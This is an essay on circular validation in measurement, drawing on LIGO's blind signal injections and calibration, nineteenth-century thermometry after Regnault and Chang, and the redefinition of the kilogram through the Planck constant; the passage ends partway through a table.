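On March 14, 2011, in Arcadia, California, Jay Marx of LIGO opened the envelope and revealed that the signal was a fake. The analysts had found it at the right time, but they had reported two black holes in Canis Major, while the injection team had meant to simulate a neutron star and a black hole elsewhere in the sky. Within hours the teams traced the mismatch to the old injection software, which contained an outdated waveform model and a sign error that reversed the signal sent to one detector. Once the analysts allowed for both errors, they recovered the right values.

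The analysts had measured the signal correctly, and the envelope, which was supposed to be the reference, was wrong. If the teams had only scored the analysts against the envelope, they would have marked correct work as a failure. They could determine which was right because they could read the injection software and because two specific corrections removed the disagreement.

The secrecy also affected how people worked. Slides from LIGO (2017) describe a scientist torn between staying up all night for a Nobel Prize and going to bed because the signal was probably fake. The envelope gave scientists a reason to doubt either belief. The habit of suspecting a fake lasted, and in LIGO's *New Territory*, a scientist remembers hearing about the 2015 signal and immediately concluding that someone had injected it. According to LIGO's report on the state of the instruments, the teams soon established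 that it was not an intended injection, blind or otherwise.

The Big Dog tested the whole process from the detector to the finished paper, but only for one strong signal of a kind the analysts expected. A single success is little evidence of how many weaker or stranger signals they would miss. The injection team had also built the signal from general relativity, so finding it could not show that real waves look the way general relativity predicts. This limitation is more serious because a search that did not assume a particular waveform would have missed the Big Dog, according to seminar slides from ICRR (2011), a Japanese cosmic-ray institute. In that search, noise would imitate the signal an estimated once in about 3.3 years, which was more often than the detection threshold of once in 8 years. The analysts' confidence came from a search that compared the data with predicted waveforms.

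### General relativity in the templates

That kind of search is called matched filtering. Computers slide a large library of predicted waveforms, or templates, along the data and look for a close match in both detectors at nearly the same time. Analysts then work out which masses, spins, distance and other properties of the source would produce the observed waveform. Both steps use general relativity.

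In *Black Hole Coalescence*, the philosopher Jamee Elder (2023) analyses the resulting circle, in which physicists have to assume their models are valid to say what a signal came from, but can establish that validity only with the same observations. The circle is hard to break because nobody can observe merging black holes in another way, and because their gravity is stronger and changes faster than in any earlier test of general relativity. Elder's concern is mostly about what produced a working detector's signal, whereas Collins's experimenters' regress was about whether a detector worked at all.

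*Fundamental Theoretical Bias in Gravitational Wave Astrophysics and the Parameterized Post-Einsteinian Framework* (Yunes and Pretorius, 2009) uses the term "fundamental bias" for the error that comes from wrongly assuming general relativity is correct. Modelling bias is the error that comes from a model not following general relativity accurately.

Modelling bias is a risk because nobody has an exact solution of Einstein's equations for two merging black holes. Physicists use approximations for the early part of the approach and supercomputer simulations for the end. They then tune faster models to the simulations, test the simulations against the approximations, and test the tuned models against the simulations again. The simulations solve Einstein's equations numerically, so programmers can also check them independently of the other models, which keeps the validation from being circular.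 They can check whether the answer settles down as they make the calculation finer, and they can compare different programs. Elder describes two programs that modelled the source of the 2015 signal with different methods and no shared routines, and whose results for the main part of the wave agreed to better than 99.9 percent. This agreement is good evidence against the kind of programming error that Weber made, but it is no evidence that Einstein's equations are right for black holes, because both programs solve those equations.

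Fundamental bias needs other checks, such as searches that assume little about the waveform. LIGO's main search of this kind looks for bursts of extra power that appear in several detectors together. It also found the 2015 signal, so the detection does not depend on templates. But these searches are less sensitive, as the Big Dog showed. When Elder wrote, they had made no confirmed detection that the template searches had missed. Analysts also still need the models to estimate the masses of the black holes.

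Another check is to subtract the best-fitting waveform from the data and see whether the remainder looks like ordinary noise. If general relativity predicts the wrong shape for the wave, part of the wave should be left over. But the check fails if general relativity predicts nearly the same wave for some other combination of masses and spins. Suppose fast-spinning black holes actually emit the waves that general relativity predicts for slower ones. The subtraction would leave only noise, and astronomers would wrongly conclude that black holes spin slowly. In trials with simulated waves that departed from general relativity, the check detected only extreme departures.

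A better test compares the early and late parts of the same signal. Analysts estimate the masses and spins of the two black holes from the early part, when they are still far apart, and use them to predict the mass and spin of the final black hole. They then estimate the final mass and spin from the late part alone. Each step assumes general relativity, but the two results can still disagree, and they probably would if the theory failed only in very strong gravity. Unlike Roxanne with her fuel gauge, the analysts could have found a mismatch, so agreement is evidence for the theory. *Tests of general relativity with GW150914* (2016) found no disagreement with the theory in any of its tests of the first signal, though the tests were not very precise for some kinds of deviation.

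Elder thinks these tests check particular assumptions in LIGO's method and, without exactly breaking the circle, go some way towards making it harmless. That seems right, and it explains why one successful test cannot replace the others. Collecting more signals does not automatically help either. Moore, Finch and colleagues (2021), in *Testing general relativity with gravitational-wave catalogs*, warn that small errors in the waveform models can build up over many events until they look like evidence against general relativity. The errors accumulate because every event is analysed with the same imperfect models.

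### Correlated noise and a gamma-ray burst

LIGO's two detectors, 3,000 km apart, can check each other only if their noise is independent. In *On the time lags of the LIGO signals*, five physicists in Copenhagen questioned whether it was (Creswell, von Hausegger et al., 2017). The 2015 gravitational wave had reached Livingston 6.9 milliseconds before Hanford. They shifted one detector's record against the other's, as Weber had done, and calculated how strongly the two were correlated at each delay. After they subtracted the best-fitting waveform, the remaining noise was most strongly correlated at about the same delay as the wave. They reported the same delay in the "calibration lines", steady oscillations near 35 Hz that LIGO adds to monitor its detectors.

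Creswell and colleagues accepted that the event's size and shape were unique, and they did not say it was noise. They argued that if something other than a gravitational wave could produce a correlation at a 7-millisecond delay, the delay was weaker evidence than LIGO had assumed. They also complained that template searches merge two questions: whether both detectors recorded the same event and whether it matches general relativity.

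The LIGO and Virgo teams replied in *A guide to LIGO-Virgo detector noise and extraction of transient gravitational-wave signals* (2019), where they repeated the calculation for the same stretches of data. When they used the leftover noise plotted in the discovery paper, they too found a correlation, of about three standard deviations at a delay of about 7.45 milliseconds. They took this as a sign that the waveform in that plot had not been subtracted perfectly, which would leave a little of the real wave in both records. When they fitted the waveform's size, timing and phase properly, the correlation disappeared. Independent analyses also found no significant correlation.

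The reply is convincing on this point. Although a better fit always leaves a smaller residual, adjusting the size, timing and phase of a fixed waveform gives the teams little freedom, and it should not remove correlated noise unless the noise happened to look like the wave. The critics had still noticed a real flaw in a published plot, and other people could settle the argument because LIGO had released the data.

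Better evidence came on August 17, 2017, when NASA's Fermi satellite, which works independently of LIGO, detected a short burst of gamma rays. The Hanford data then turned out to contain a gravitational-wave signal from a merger less than two seconds before the burst. Data from Livingston and Virgo confirmed the signal, now called GW170817, and helped locate its source. Within eleven hours, astronomers had found a new point of light there, about 130 million light years away. It faded over the following weeks as models of merging neutron stars predicted.

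Elder (2024), in *Independent Evidence in Multi-messenger Astrophysics*, explains why this counts as an outside check. She calls two lines of evidence independent if they share no background assumptions. A gamma-ray detector doesn't use LIGO's mirrors or templates, and ground noise at Livingston can't affect a satellite. If LIGO's signals came from correlated noise, one would be very unlikely to occur within two seconds of a gamma-ray burst and point to a new light in the sky.

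The event also tested the theory. Gravitational waves and light had travelled for 130 million years and arrived within about two seconds of each other, so unless they set out at very different times, their speeds agree to about one part in 10¹⁵. According to the abstract reproduced in telescoper (2017), *Strong constraints on cosmological gravity from GW170817 and GRB 170817A*, this places stringent limits on several rival theories of gravity. The event is much weaker evidence about black holes. Most of LIGO's signals come from merging black holes, which astronomers don't expect to give off any light, so other telescopes have nothing to see.

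### Calibrating a detector with the waves it detects

Loud enough signals can now help calibrate the detectors. Abac and colleagues first tried this on a wave that arrived on September 25, 2024, when the Hanford detector was miscalibrated. A setting in the control system did not match the one in the model, so the strain was wrong by up to about 20 percent in size and 12 degrees in phase. The physicists knew this from their usual direct measurements, but for the test they assumed almost nothing about Hanford's calibration and inferred the error from the wave by finding the correction that made the data fit a waveform from general relativity. The result agreed well with the direct measurements but was less precise. The comparison also revealed a long-standing inconsistency in how the analysis handled calibration errors.

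For a gravitational wave detected on February 7, 2025, researchers had no direct measurement of the Hanford detector's calibration. The detector had just started up and was still settling, so they had to estimate the calibration error from the wave itself. When they instead treated all the detectors as perfectly calibrated, an error between about 40 and 60 Hz looked like a wobble in the black holes' orbit.

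This partly reintroduces the circularity. If *h* is a waveform predicted by general relativity and *d* is the recorded data, an analyst who is free to choose any correction η can set η = *h*/*d*, and the corrected data will match the theory perfectly. Any real departure from general relativity would then be mistaken for a detector fault, and a test of the theory with those data could not fail.

Abac and colleagues avoided this by leaving only Hanford's correction free and limiting the corrections for Livingston and Virgo to what direct measurements allowed. A departure from general relativity would be in the wave and should appear in all the detectors, while a fault at Hanford affects only that one. For the 2025 signal, most of this protection came from Livingston, where the signal stood about 48 times above the noise, compared with about 8 times at Virgo. The photon calibrators also supplied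 the absolute scale of the strain, which the wave could not, because Hanford's data alone cannot distinguish a detector that overstates every strain from a correct detector and a closer source.

The same paper uses the 2025 signal to test general relativity and obtains the tightest limits so far on some kinds of deviation. Most of these tests allow for calibration errors, which lowers the risk of mistaking one for new physics but also makes a small, real deviation easier to miss. This problem could grow with the next generation of detectors, which may record waves a thousand times stronger than the noise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that using general relativity and the signals to calibrate those detectors may eventually be key to reaching the accuracy they need. If this method replaced the lasers at every site, physicists would need another reference, such as a rotating mass or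 a flash of light from the source of the waves, before they could use the waves to test the theory.

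## How thermometers were checked before there was a standard of temperature

LIGO's physicists can send a power sensor they doubt to a national standards laboratory. Eighteenth-century thermometer makers had no such laboratory, because nobody had a trusted measurement of temperature to compare a thermometer with. Their instruments disagreed badly. Suppose a maker fills three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, marks each one 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point, and divides the space between into equal degrees. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads about 44 and the water one about 26.

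### The problem of nomic measurement

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang explains why thermometer makers couldn't just test which fluid measured temperature correctly. He calls the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws"). NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, lay out the argument. Scientists want to measure a quantity *X*, here temperature, that they cannot observe directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, *Y*, such as the height of a column of mercury. To do this they need a law, *X* = *f*(*Y*). But they cannot discover or test *f* by experiment, because they would need values of *X* as well as *Y*, and they have no values of *X* until they know *f*.

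A maker who divides the tube into equal degrees assumes that *f* is a straight line. That cannot be true of mercury, alcohol and water all at once, because thermometers filled with them give different readings at the same temperature.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, tried to calculate true temperatures by mixing ice-cold and boiling water in known proportions. His scale put boiling water at 80 degrees, so a mixture of equal parts should be at 40. In that mixture a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, and De Luc concluded that nature had surely meant mercury for thermometers. However, his calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc thought, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler.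 Settling the disagreement by experiment would have required heating water through equal steps of temperature, and they needed a thermometer they could trust to measure those steps.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Ernst Mach later held that no fluid expands more uniformly than another until scientists choose one as the standard. The chosen thermometer is then right by definition. This removes the circularity but makes the choice look arbitrary, whereas in practice scientists choose standards partly on experimental grounds and replace them when they find better ones.

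### Regnault's comparability test

In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to make progress without knowing *f*. He required only that thermometers of one type be comparable, meaning that they all give the same reading in the same circumstances, even if they are built differently. This demand for reliability needs very little theory. De Luc had to assume something about how water takes up heat, whereas Regnault assumed only that a body has one temperature at a time. Chang calls this assumption the principle of single value, and thinks that neither logic nor experience can prove it.

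Regnault tested mercury thermometers made with four kinds of glass. They agreed at 0°C and 100°C because he had calibrated them at those points, but their readings diverged above 100°C. The table shows how many degrees each one read above or below an air thermometer, calculated from the readings in NYU's notes.

| Glass around the mercury | Air at 150 | Air at 200 | Air at 250 | Air at 300 | Air at 350 |
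|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal | +0.40 | +1.25 | +3.00 | +5.72 | +10.50 |
| Ordinary glass | −0.20 | −0.30 | +0.05 | +1.08 | +4.00 |
| Green glass | +0.30 | +0.80 | +1.85 | – | – |
| Swedish glass | +0.15 | +0.50 | +1.44 | – | – |

Both the mercury and the glass in a thermometer expand when heated, and different glasses expand by different amounts. Two mercury thermometers that matched perfectly at 100 degrees were 6.5 degrees apart at 350 degrees.

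Regnault compared two air thermometers filled with air at different densities. At the freezing point, the pressure was about 763 mm of mercury in one and about 583 mm in the other. Their readings differed by 0.02 degrees at around 212 degrees and by 0.29 degrees near 340, the top of the range. Regnault announced that he would use only the air thermometer for temperatures above 100 degrees.

To get this result, he had used mercury thermometers, the type he was discrediting, to measure the temperature of the air in thin tubes outside the instrument's heated bulb. Chang thinks this was legitimate. The tubes held little air and stayed at temperatures where mercury thermometers still agreed fairly well, so an error there would hardly have changed the final reading.

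### Why agreement could reject mercury but not confirm air

Regnault rejected the mercury thermometer as a standard without knowing any true temperatures. If two thermometers of the same type give different readings for the same bath, at least one is wrong, so the type can't serve as a standard. How much he rejected depends on how we define the type. Mercury thermometers made of ordinary glass stayed within about 0.3 degrees of the air thermometer up to 250 degrees, so a maker could have replied by specifying that glass. The maker would then have had to show that thermometers made from it agreed with one another.

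Passing the test proves much less. Suppose that *T* is the true temperature and that every air thermometer, whatever its density, reads

*g*(*T*) = *T* + *T*(*T* − 100)/5000.

Such a thermometer is correct at 0 and 100, but it reads 49.5 at 50 degrees and 312 at 300 degrees. Two of them would always agree, so Regnault would have found no difference between them. His comparison would also have missed countless other distortions. Gay-Lussac and Dalton had already found in 1802 that different gases expand by the same fraction when they warm by the same amount, which encouraged the belief that gases expand uniformly. But all gases could follow the same curve even if that curve were not a straight line.

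The agreement was still informative, because Regnault could have found a mismatch, as he did with mercury. If the errors of air thermometers depended on density, he would probably have seen a larger difference, so he had good reason to think that they didn't. But he would have seen the same agreement whether air expanded uniformly or every air thermometer had the distortion *g*, so his result could not favour either explanation. Similarly, when AI judges agree because they learned from the same data, their agreement can't show whether they are accurate or share an error.

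Instruments can also seem to agree because the test is too coarse. Regnault compared air thermometers with ones containing hydrogen and carbon dioxide and found differences of no more than 0.2 degrees, which he considered within his experimental error. He concluded that one gas would do as well as another. *High Temperatures*, an old textbook on thermometry, describes Chappuis's later, much more precise comparisons at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. Between 0 and 100 degrees, nitrogen and hydrogen thermometers differed systematically by about 0.01 degrees, and nitrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers by up to about 0.06. The Bureau had to choose one gas and chose hydrogen.

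With sulphur dioxide, the difference was large enough for Regnault to detect: near 320 degrees, it read almost 3 degrees lower than air. The two gases therefore could not both expand uniformly, but it took further evidence to tell which one did not. Chang also points out that the test may be inconclusive, because two types of thermometer might each be perfectly consistent yet disagree with each other, or every type might fail.

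### From sensation to absolute temperature

According to Chang, scientists made further progress through what he calls epistemic iteration. They provisionally adopted an imperfect standard, used it to build a better one, and then used the better one to correct the first.

NYU's notes illustrate this with a problem Daniel Fahrenheit faced when he mixed liquids at different temperatures. The vessel warms or cools the mixture unless it starts at the mixture's temperature, which the experimenter is trying to find. Chang's solution is to start the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measure the mixture, set the vessel to that reading and repeat the experiment. Suppose the right answer is 60 degrees, the first guess is 50, and the vessel takes a tenth as much heat per degree as the liquids. The first result is (60 + 0.1 × 50)/1.1, or about 59.1, and the next two are 59.92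 and 59.99. Each round divides the error by 11, and a different first guess would lead to the same answer.

Thermometry began with the sense of touch. People noticed that liquids and gases swelled when they felt hotter, and built thermoscopes, tubes that showed this swelling without a numbered scale. They then began to trust the thermoscope over their own skin. A cave feels cool in summer and warm in winter, but a thermoscope shows that it is warmer in summer (Isaac 2019, *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*). A good reason to prefer the thermoscope is that skin fails Regnault's test. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same lukewarm bowl, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

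To put numbers on the tube, makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. The astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman graduated thermometers by his own standard. Boiling water proved unreliable as a shared one. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) describes how De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove the air from its water, then heated the water to 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively. Steam just above boiling water, at a stated atmospheric pressure, was steadier. An experimenter can check this with an unnumbered thermoscope by seeing whether the column keeps returning to the same mark. The barometer, which measures pressure without a thermometer, helped explain why the column sometimes didn't return to it.

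Scientists also had to extend the scale beyond the range in which they had tested it. To find the temperature at which mercury freezes, Henry Cavendish had to assume that mercury kept contracting regularly down to its freezing point. Claude Pouillet later compared an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and a thermocouple, which produces a voltage that depends on temperature, and all gave about −40°C. This was better evidence than agreement between two air thermometers, because there is no obvious reason why a peculiarity in how fluids expand would affect a voltage in the same way.

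None of this explained why air should define the scale. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, praised Regnault's work in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* but called the air scale "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". He wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance, and he based one on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. In that theory, the work a perfect engine gets from a unit of heat depends only on the temperatures of the hot and cold bodies it runs between. Thomson defined the degree so that a unit of heat passing from any temperature to one a degree lower would do the same amount of work.

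He still needed the old scale to build the new one. To relate the two, he used Regnault's measurements of the pressure and latent heat of steam, which Regnault had recorded against the air thermometer. The results indicated that a degree on the air scale corresponded to less work at high temperatures than at low ones.

Thomson also had to correct the theory. In 1848 he thought it "probably impossible" to convert heat into work. James Joule's experiments changed his mind, and by 1852 his *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat* treated heat as a motion of particles. On the revised scale, if a perfect engine takes in heat *Q*₁ at temperature *T*₁ and gives out *Q*₂ at *T*₂, then *T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂.

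Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Joule and Thomson connected the definition to real thermometers by forcing gases through a porous plug. An ideal gas would come out at the same temperature as it went in. Real gases came out slightly warmer or cooler, and from the size of the change physicists could calculate how far a gas thermometer departed from the absolute scale. Joule and Thomson measured the change with ordinary thermometers, but this introduced little error because the correction was small. A 2 percent error in a correction of 0.1 degrees changes the result by only 0.002 degrees. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a nineteenth-century paper, these experiments established that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with the absolute scale for practical purposes.

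### Whether iteration leads anywhere

Repeated correction can also make instruments agree without making them right. Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* retells a story popular in metrology. A retired sea captain on Zanzibar fires a gun at noon each day by his watch, which he sets by the clock in the watchmaker's window. The watchmaker sets the clock by the gun. The watch and the clock could agree perfectly and both be an hour slow.

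Fahrenheit's vessel has the same weakness. Iteration removes the vessel's error but not the thermometer's. If the thermometer has the distortion *g*, the procedure still converges, but the final reading is 59.5 instead of 60.

Chang replies that nobody can measure progress by closeness to the truth, because the only way to compare a thermometer with the true temperature is to use another thermometer. He proposes to judge progress by epistemic virtues, the qualities that scientists generally value in a body of knowledge, such as consistency, precision, simplicity, scope and the ability to predict new phenomena. A later standard is better than an earlier one if it has some of these virtues to a greater degree.

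Chang is right that scientists can't check their measurements against the truth, but his reply is too permissive as it stands, because the captain and the watchmaker have consistency and simplicity, and with better clocks they could have precision too. Isaac's 2019 paper gives a stricter answer. He argues that scientists cannot get ever more precise values, or the same value from methods with different theoretical assumptions, unless something in the world stays fixed while they measure it. Increasing precision would then show that something is fixed, but thermometry needs more than that, since a thermometer with the distortion *g* repeats its readings just as exactly as a correct one. Agreement between different methods is much harder to get by accident.

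Different methods can still agree on a wrong value, though, as Isaac's history of the speed of light shows. In 1941 Raymond Birge reviewed the best measurements and recommended 299,776 km/s, with an uncertainty of 4 km/s. Six investigators using four different methods had produced eight results that supported a value near this one. The modern value is more than 16 km/s higher. Birge later noticed that the eight results had agreed with each other about twice as closely as their stated errors implied they should. He suspected that experimenters looked for mistakes until their answer came close to the accepted one, and then stopped.

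Engineers using radar to locate aircraft during the Second World War found that the official speed of light gave them wrong distances. Carl Aslakson compared radar distances with ground surveys and calculated a speed of 299,792.4 km/s. Mary Jane Camplair, working separately for the Army Map Service, got 299,792.3. Isaac gives much of the credit to the precision of the new measurements. But the main experiment behind the old value had also been the most precise of its day, so the surveyed distances seem at least as important. Physicists now often guard against Birge's problem by hiding part of the data from themselves. In a recent measurement of the muon, a subatomic particle, an outsider secretly changed the rate of the experiment's clock so that the analysts could not know whether their answer matched any prediction until they had finished.

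Chang's reply therefore works for temperature mainly because the virtues that the absolute scale gained included links to two other measurements, either of which could have conflicted with the air thermometer. Thomson tied temperature to work, which engineers can measure with weights and heights, and to heat, which they can measure by how much ice it melts. If the scale had gained only consistency and simplicity, scientists would have had little reason to think that they had escaped circular validation.

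The people checking thermometers could also agree on a fixed meaning for temperature. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues that this is not possible for quality of life, which means different things to different people. Two quality-of-life questionnaires can give different results even if neither contains a mistake, so a disagreement between them does not show that something is wrong with the instruments, as a disagreement between thermometers did for Regnault.

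## The kilogram and the chain of calibrations behind a measurement

Governments could declare a standard for mass, whereas thermometer makers had to build a standard of temperature from instruments they could not check. From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of the International Prototype of the Kilogram, a platinum-iridium cylinder that the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) keeps in Sèvres, near Paris. Metrologists replaced it because they could not tell whether its mass was changing. Laboratories now derive the kilogram from a constant of nature, but their results still differ slightly.

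### From a shop scale to the definition

An inspector checks a grocer's scale with test weights. A calibration company has compared those weights with more accurate ones of its own, and a national laboratory has compared the company's weights with a national standard. In the United States, that standard is K20, a platinum-iridium cylinder. According to Kubarych and Abbott, NIST periodically sends K20 to the BIPM for recalibration. Until 2019, the BIPM's own working standards took their values from the International Prototype.

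A chain of the same kind makes LIGO's measurements of laser power traceable. JCGM's *metrological traceability*, an entry in the International Vocabulary of Metrology, adds that the chain to the reference must be unbroken and that each calibration in it contributes to the uncertainty. The reference can be a practical realisation of a unit, a measurement procedure or a physical standard. Its description must include the date it was used to set up the chain. This date matters because physical standards change.

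Suppose a national standard has an uncertainty of 20 micrograms (µg). Comparing the company's weight with it adds 30 µg, and comparing the inspector's weight with the company's adds 60 µg. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined uncertainty is

√(20² + 30² + 60²) = √4900 = 70 µg.

The least accurate step in the chain contributes most of the total uncertainty, so even a perfect national standard would reduce the total only to 67 µg. Uncertainties this small don't matter to a grocer whose scale reads to the nearest gram.

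The rule fails when the links share errors. If two errors have correlation *r*, the square of their combined uncertainty is *u*₁² + *u*₂² + 2*ru*₁*u*₂. If all the uncertainty came from one faulty barometer that all three laboratories used to correct for air buoyancy, and it shifted every result in the same direction, the uncertainties would add directly, to 110 µg.

If the inspector calibrates ten weights against the same company weight, any error in that weight passes to all ten. Averaging the ten doesn't remove the error, and comparing them with one another can't reveal it. *CCM.M-K8.2024 Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) separates this kind of shared error from the error in individual comparisons. When laboratories send weights to the BIPM, the uncertainty of comparing each weight with the BIPM's reference cylinder is about 1.5 µg. The uncertainty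 of each weight's mass relative to the definition of the kilogram is about 12 µg, most of it common to all the weights. That common part cancels when the BIPM compares the laboratories with one another, so for this purpose the BIPM's cylinder has to be stable but doesn't have to be accurate.

### A standard that could not be wrong

The International Prototype's mass was exactly one kilogram by definition, so no measurement could have shown that it was too heavy or too light. The definition applied to the cylinder after a set cleaning procedure, so dirt didn't count, but a scratch that removed metal would have slightly increased the mass of every other object as measured in kilograms.

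The BIPM also kept six official copies of the Prototype, made of the same alloy. Over about a century, many of the copies gained roughly 50 µg, or one part in 20 million, relative to the Prototype. Because the kilogram was defined as the Prototype's mass, the copies had gained mass by definition. But nobody could tell which cylinders had physically changed, because a balance gives only the difference between two masses, which stays the same if both change by the same amount. The Prototype might have lost 50 µg, the copies might have gained 50 µg, or the Prototype might have lost 80 µg while the copies lost 30 µg. The fact that several copies diverged from the Prototype together doesn't prove that the Prototype changed, since cylinders of one alloy with similar histories could also have changed together.

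In 2014 the BIPM took the Prototype out for the first time in over twenty years. Stock (2015), in *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg redefinition*, reports that the copies had changed by an average of only 1 µg since the last comparison, so the old trend had not continued. But the working standards, which the BIPM used for everyday calibrations, had all lost between 18 and 88 µg relative to the Prototype. The BIPM had noticed them drifting apart from one another but had missed the drift they shared. As a result, the masses it assigned were 35 µg too high, although it had estimated its uncertainty at 7 µg. The standards it had used most had lost the most mass, which suggested wear.

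The Consultative Committee for Mass and Related Quantities (CCM), which advises on the kilogram, recorded that the BIPM would update certificates it had issued over eleven years, while the published comparisons between national laboratories would stand (CCM, 2015). The committee noted that the laboratories' masses had agreed well. The chain of calibrations had been unbroken and documented throughout, but laboratories that had sent their standards to the BIPM at about the same time had received nearly the same error, so their agreement could not have exposed it.

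### Two ways to reach the Planck constant

The new definition of the kilogram fixes the numerical value of the Planck constant, *h*, which relates a photon's energy to its frequency. The unit of *h* combines the kilogram, the metre and the second. The metre and the second already had definitions based on nature, so fixing the value of *h* also fixes the kilogram. Physicists first had to measure *h* using the old kilogram so that the new unit would be the same size. *Precision measurements of the Planck and Avogadro constants* (2013) explains that they could then run the same experiments in reverse, using the fixed value of *h* to measure a mass.

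One of these experiments is the Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force. A current *I* through a coil in a magnetic field supports a mass *m*, so *mg* = *BLI*, where *g* is the local acceleration due to gravity, *B* is the strength of the field and *L* is the length of the wire. *BL* is hard to measure accurately. The experimenters therefore remove the current and move the coil through the same field at a speed *v*, which produces a voltage *U* = *BLv*. Combining the equations gives

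*mgv* = *UI*.

Two quantum effects connect the right-hand side to *h*. The Josephson effect gives voltages in multiples of *hf*/2*e*, where *f* is a microwave frequency and *e* is the charge of an electron. The quantum Hall effect gives resistances equal to *h*/*e*² divided by a whole number. When the experimenters use these to express the voltage and the current, *e* cancels and

*m* = *khf*₁*f*₂/(*gv*),

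where *k* is a known number that depends on the set-up. They still have to measure *g* and *v*, and align the coil very carefully.

The other method is to count atoms. Laboratories use a nearly perfect sphere, about 94 mm across, cut from a crystal of almost pure silicon-28. The atoms form a repeating pattern of cubes, with eight atoms per cube, so a sphere of volume *V* with cubes of side *a* contains 8*V*/*a*³ atoms, or about 2 × 10²⁵. Physicists measure *V* with lasers and *a* with the help of X-rays. They correct the count for missing atoms, traces of other isotopes and the thin layer of oxide on the surface. Other experiments have established the ratio of *h* to the mass of an atom very accurately, so weighing the sphere gives *h*.

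A misaligned coil can distort the balance's result and a mistake about the oxide layer can distort the sphere's, but neither error affects the other method, so agreement between the two is much better evidence than agreement between two cylinders of the same alloy. But before 2019 both methods used weights whose calibration traced back to the BIPM. If a kilogram weight was 35 µg lighter than its certificate stated, it raised the measured value of *h* by 3.5 parts in 10⁸ in either experiment, so the two results could have agreed and still been wrong. *A summary of the Planck constant measurements using a watt balance* (Schlamminger, Steiner and colleagues, 2015) had to correct NIST's latest value for the BIPM's calibration error.

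### How much agreement the committee required

In 2013 the CCM set conditions for the change. At least three independent experiments, including both methods, had to give consistent values of *h* with uncertainties no larger than 5 parts in 10⁸ (50 µg in a kilogram), and at least one had to reach 2 parts in 10⁸. The laboratories also had to compare their weights as directly as possible with the International Prototype, to limit errors in the calibration link that both methods shared.

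Agreement had been hard to reach. In 2007 a British balance's result differed significantly from NIST's, although both balances worked on the same principle. In 2011 the value from counting atoms differed from a Kibble balance's by 3.7 times their combined uncertainty. *Accuracy assessment of the measurement of the 28Si lattice parameter* (Massa, Sasso and colleagues, 2015) describes how this discrepancy led physicists to recheck the spacing of the silicon atoms.

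Another dispute was about the isotopes in the silicon. *Progress on accurate measurement of the Planck constant* (2014) reports that Canada's National Research Council (NRC) measured them itself. With that measurement, the sphere gave a value of *h* consistent with the NRC's own balance but 6.2 parts in 10⁸ above the original atom-counting result. NIST and Japan's national laboratory then measured the isotopes too, and both got values close to the original. The agreement between the NRC's two values of *h* therefore seems to have been partly luck.

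NIST had colleagues add a secret offset to the mass on its balance to guard against stopping once the answer looked right, the habit that Birge suspected in measurements of the speed of light. According to NIST, Stephan Schlamminger learned the offset in June 2013 in front of experts in Ottawa and calculated the new value on the spot. The new value was closer to the other laboratories' values than NIST's old one, but the team could not be sure which of its upgrades, if any, had caused the change.

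CCM (2017) recommended going ahead. It listed the conditions as met, but the requirement about the three experiments no longer included the word "consistent", and it acknowledged that the most recent results failed the standard chi-squared test of consistency. Minutes from the BIPM describe the data as "somewhat inconsistent" and report that increasing the uncertainty of *h* from 6 to 10 parts in a billion reduced the discrepancies to an acceptable size. The CCM's own record is a better guide than NIST's public account, which says that the values had to agree at a confidence level of 95 percent and that the laboratories achieved this.

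Going ahead was still reasonable, because ten parts in a billion is 10 µg in a kilogram, and the best calibrations national laboratories offered in 2015 had uncertainties of 28 µg or more.

The new definition took effect on 20 May 2019 and set *h* at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. The best estimate of the International Prototype's mass was still one kilogram, but it now had an uncertainty of 10 µg. Under the old definition, the corresponding uncertainty had been in the value of *h*.

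Physics Today's *A new exquisitely precise determination of Planck's constant* acknowledges that this procedure may look circular, because NIST used a copy of the Prototype to measure the constant that would replace it. The article answers that *h*, unlike a cylinder, does not change. It also matters that physicists used the old standard only to choose a value for *h*. A small error in that value would make the new kilogram slightly larger or smaller than the old one, but not wrong. The reasoning would become circular if someone cited the 2019 match between the two kilograms as evidence that the Prototype had never changed.

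### The consensus value

Under the new definition, any laboratory with a suitable experiment can make its own kilogram. *Dissemination of the kilogram following its redefinition* (Stock, Davidson and Fang, 2022) estimates that kilograms from the experiments available in 2017 would have differed by up to 70 µg. The CCM therefore asked laboratories to base their calibrations on a shared average, the consensus value, until the experiments agreed well enough.

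The average comes from key comparisons, formal tests of how well national laboratories agree. Each laboratory uses its own experiment to determine the mass of one or two 1 kg weights, then sends the weights to the BIPM, which compares them all. The BIPM then calculates a reference value, counting results with smaller uncertainties more heavily. The consensus value is based on the mean of the last three reference values, and the CCM expresses it as the mass of the International Prototype.

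The two laboratories with the smallest uncertainties in 2019 were the NRC, which uses a Kibble balance, and Germany's PTB, which uses silicon spheres. The table gives their results and the reference values from Stock and Davidson (2026), *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*. The figures are in micrograms above or below the masses that the BIPM's cylinders give.

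| Comparison | NRC | PTB | Gap | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
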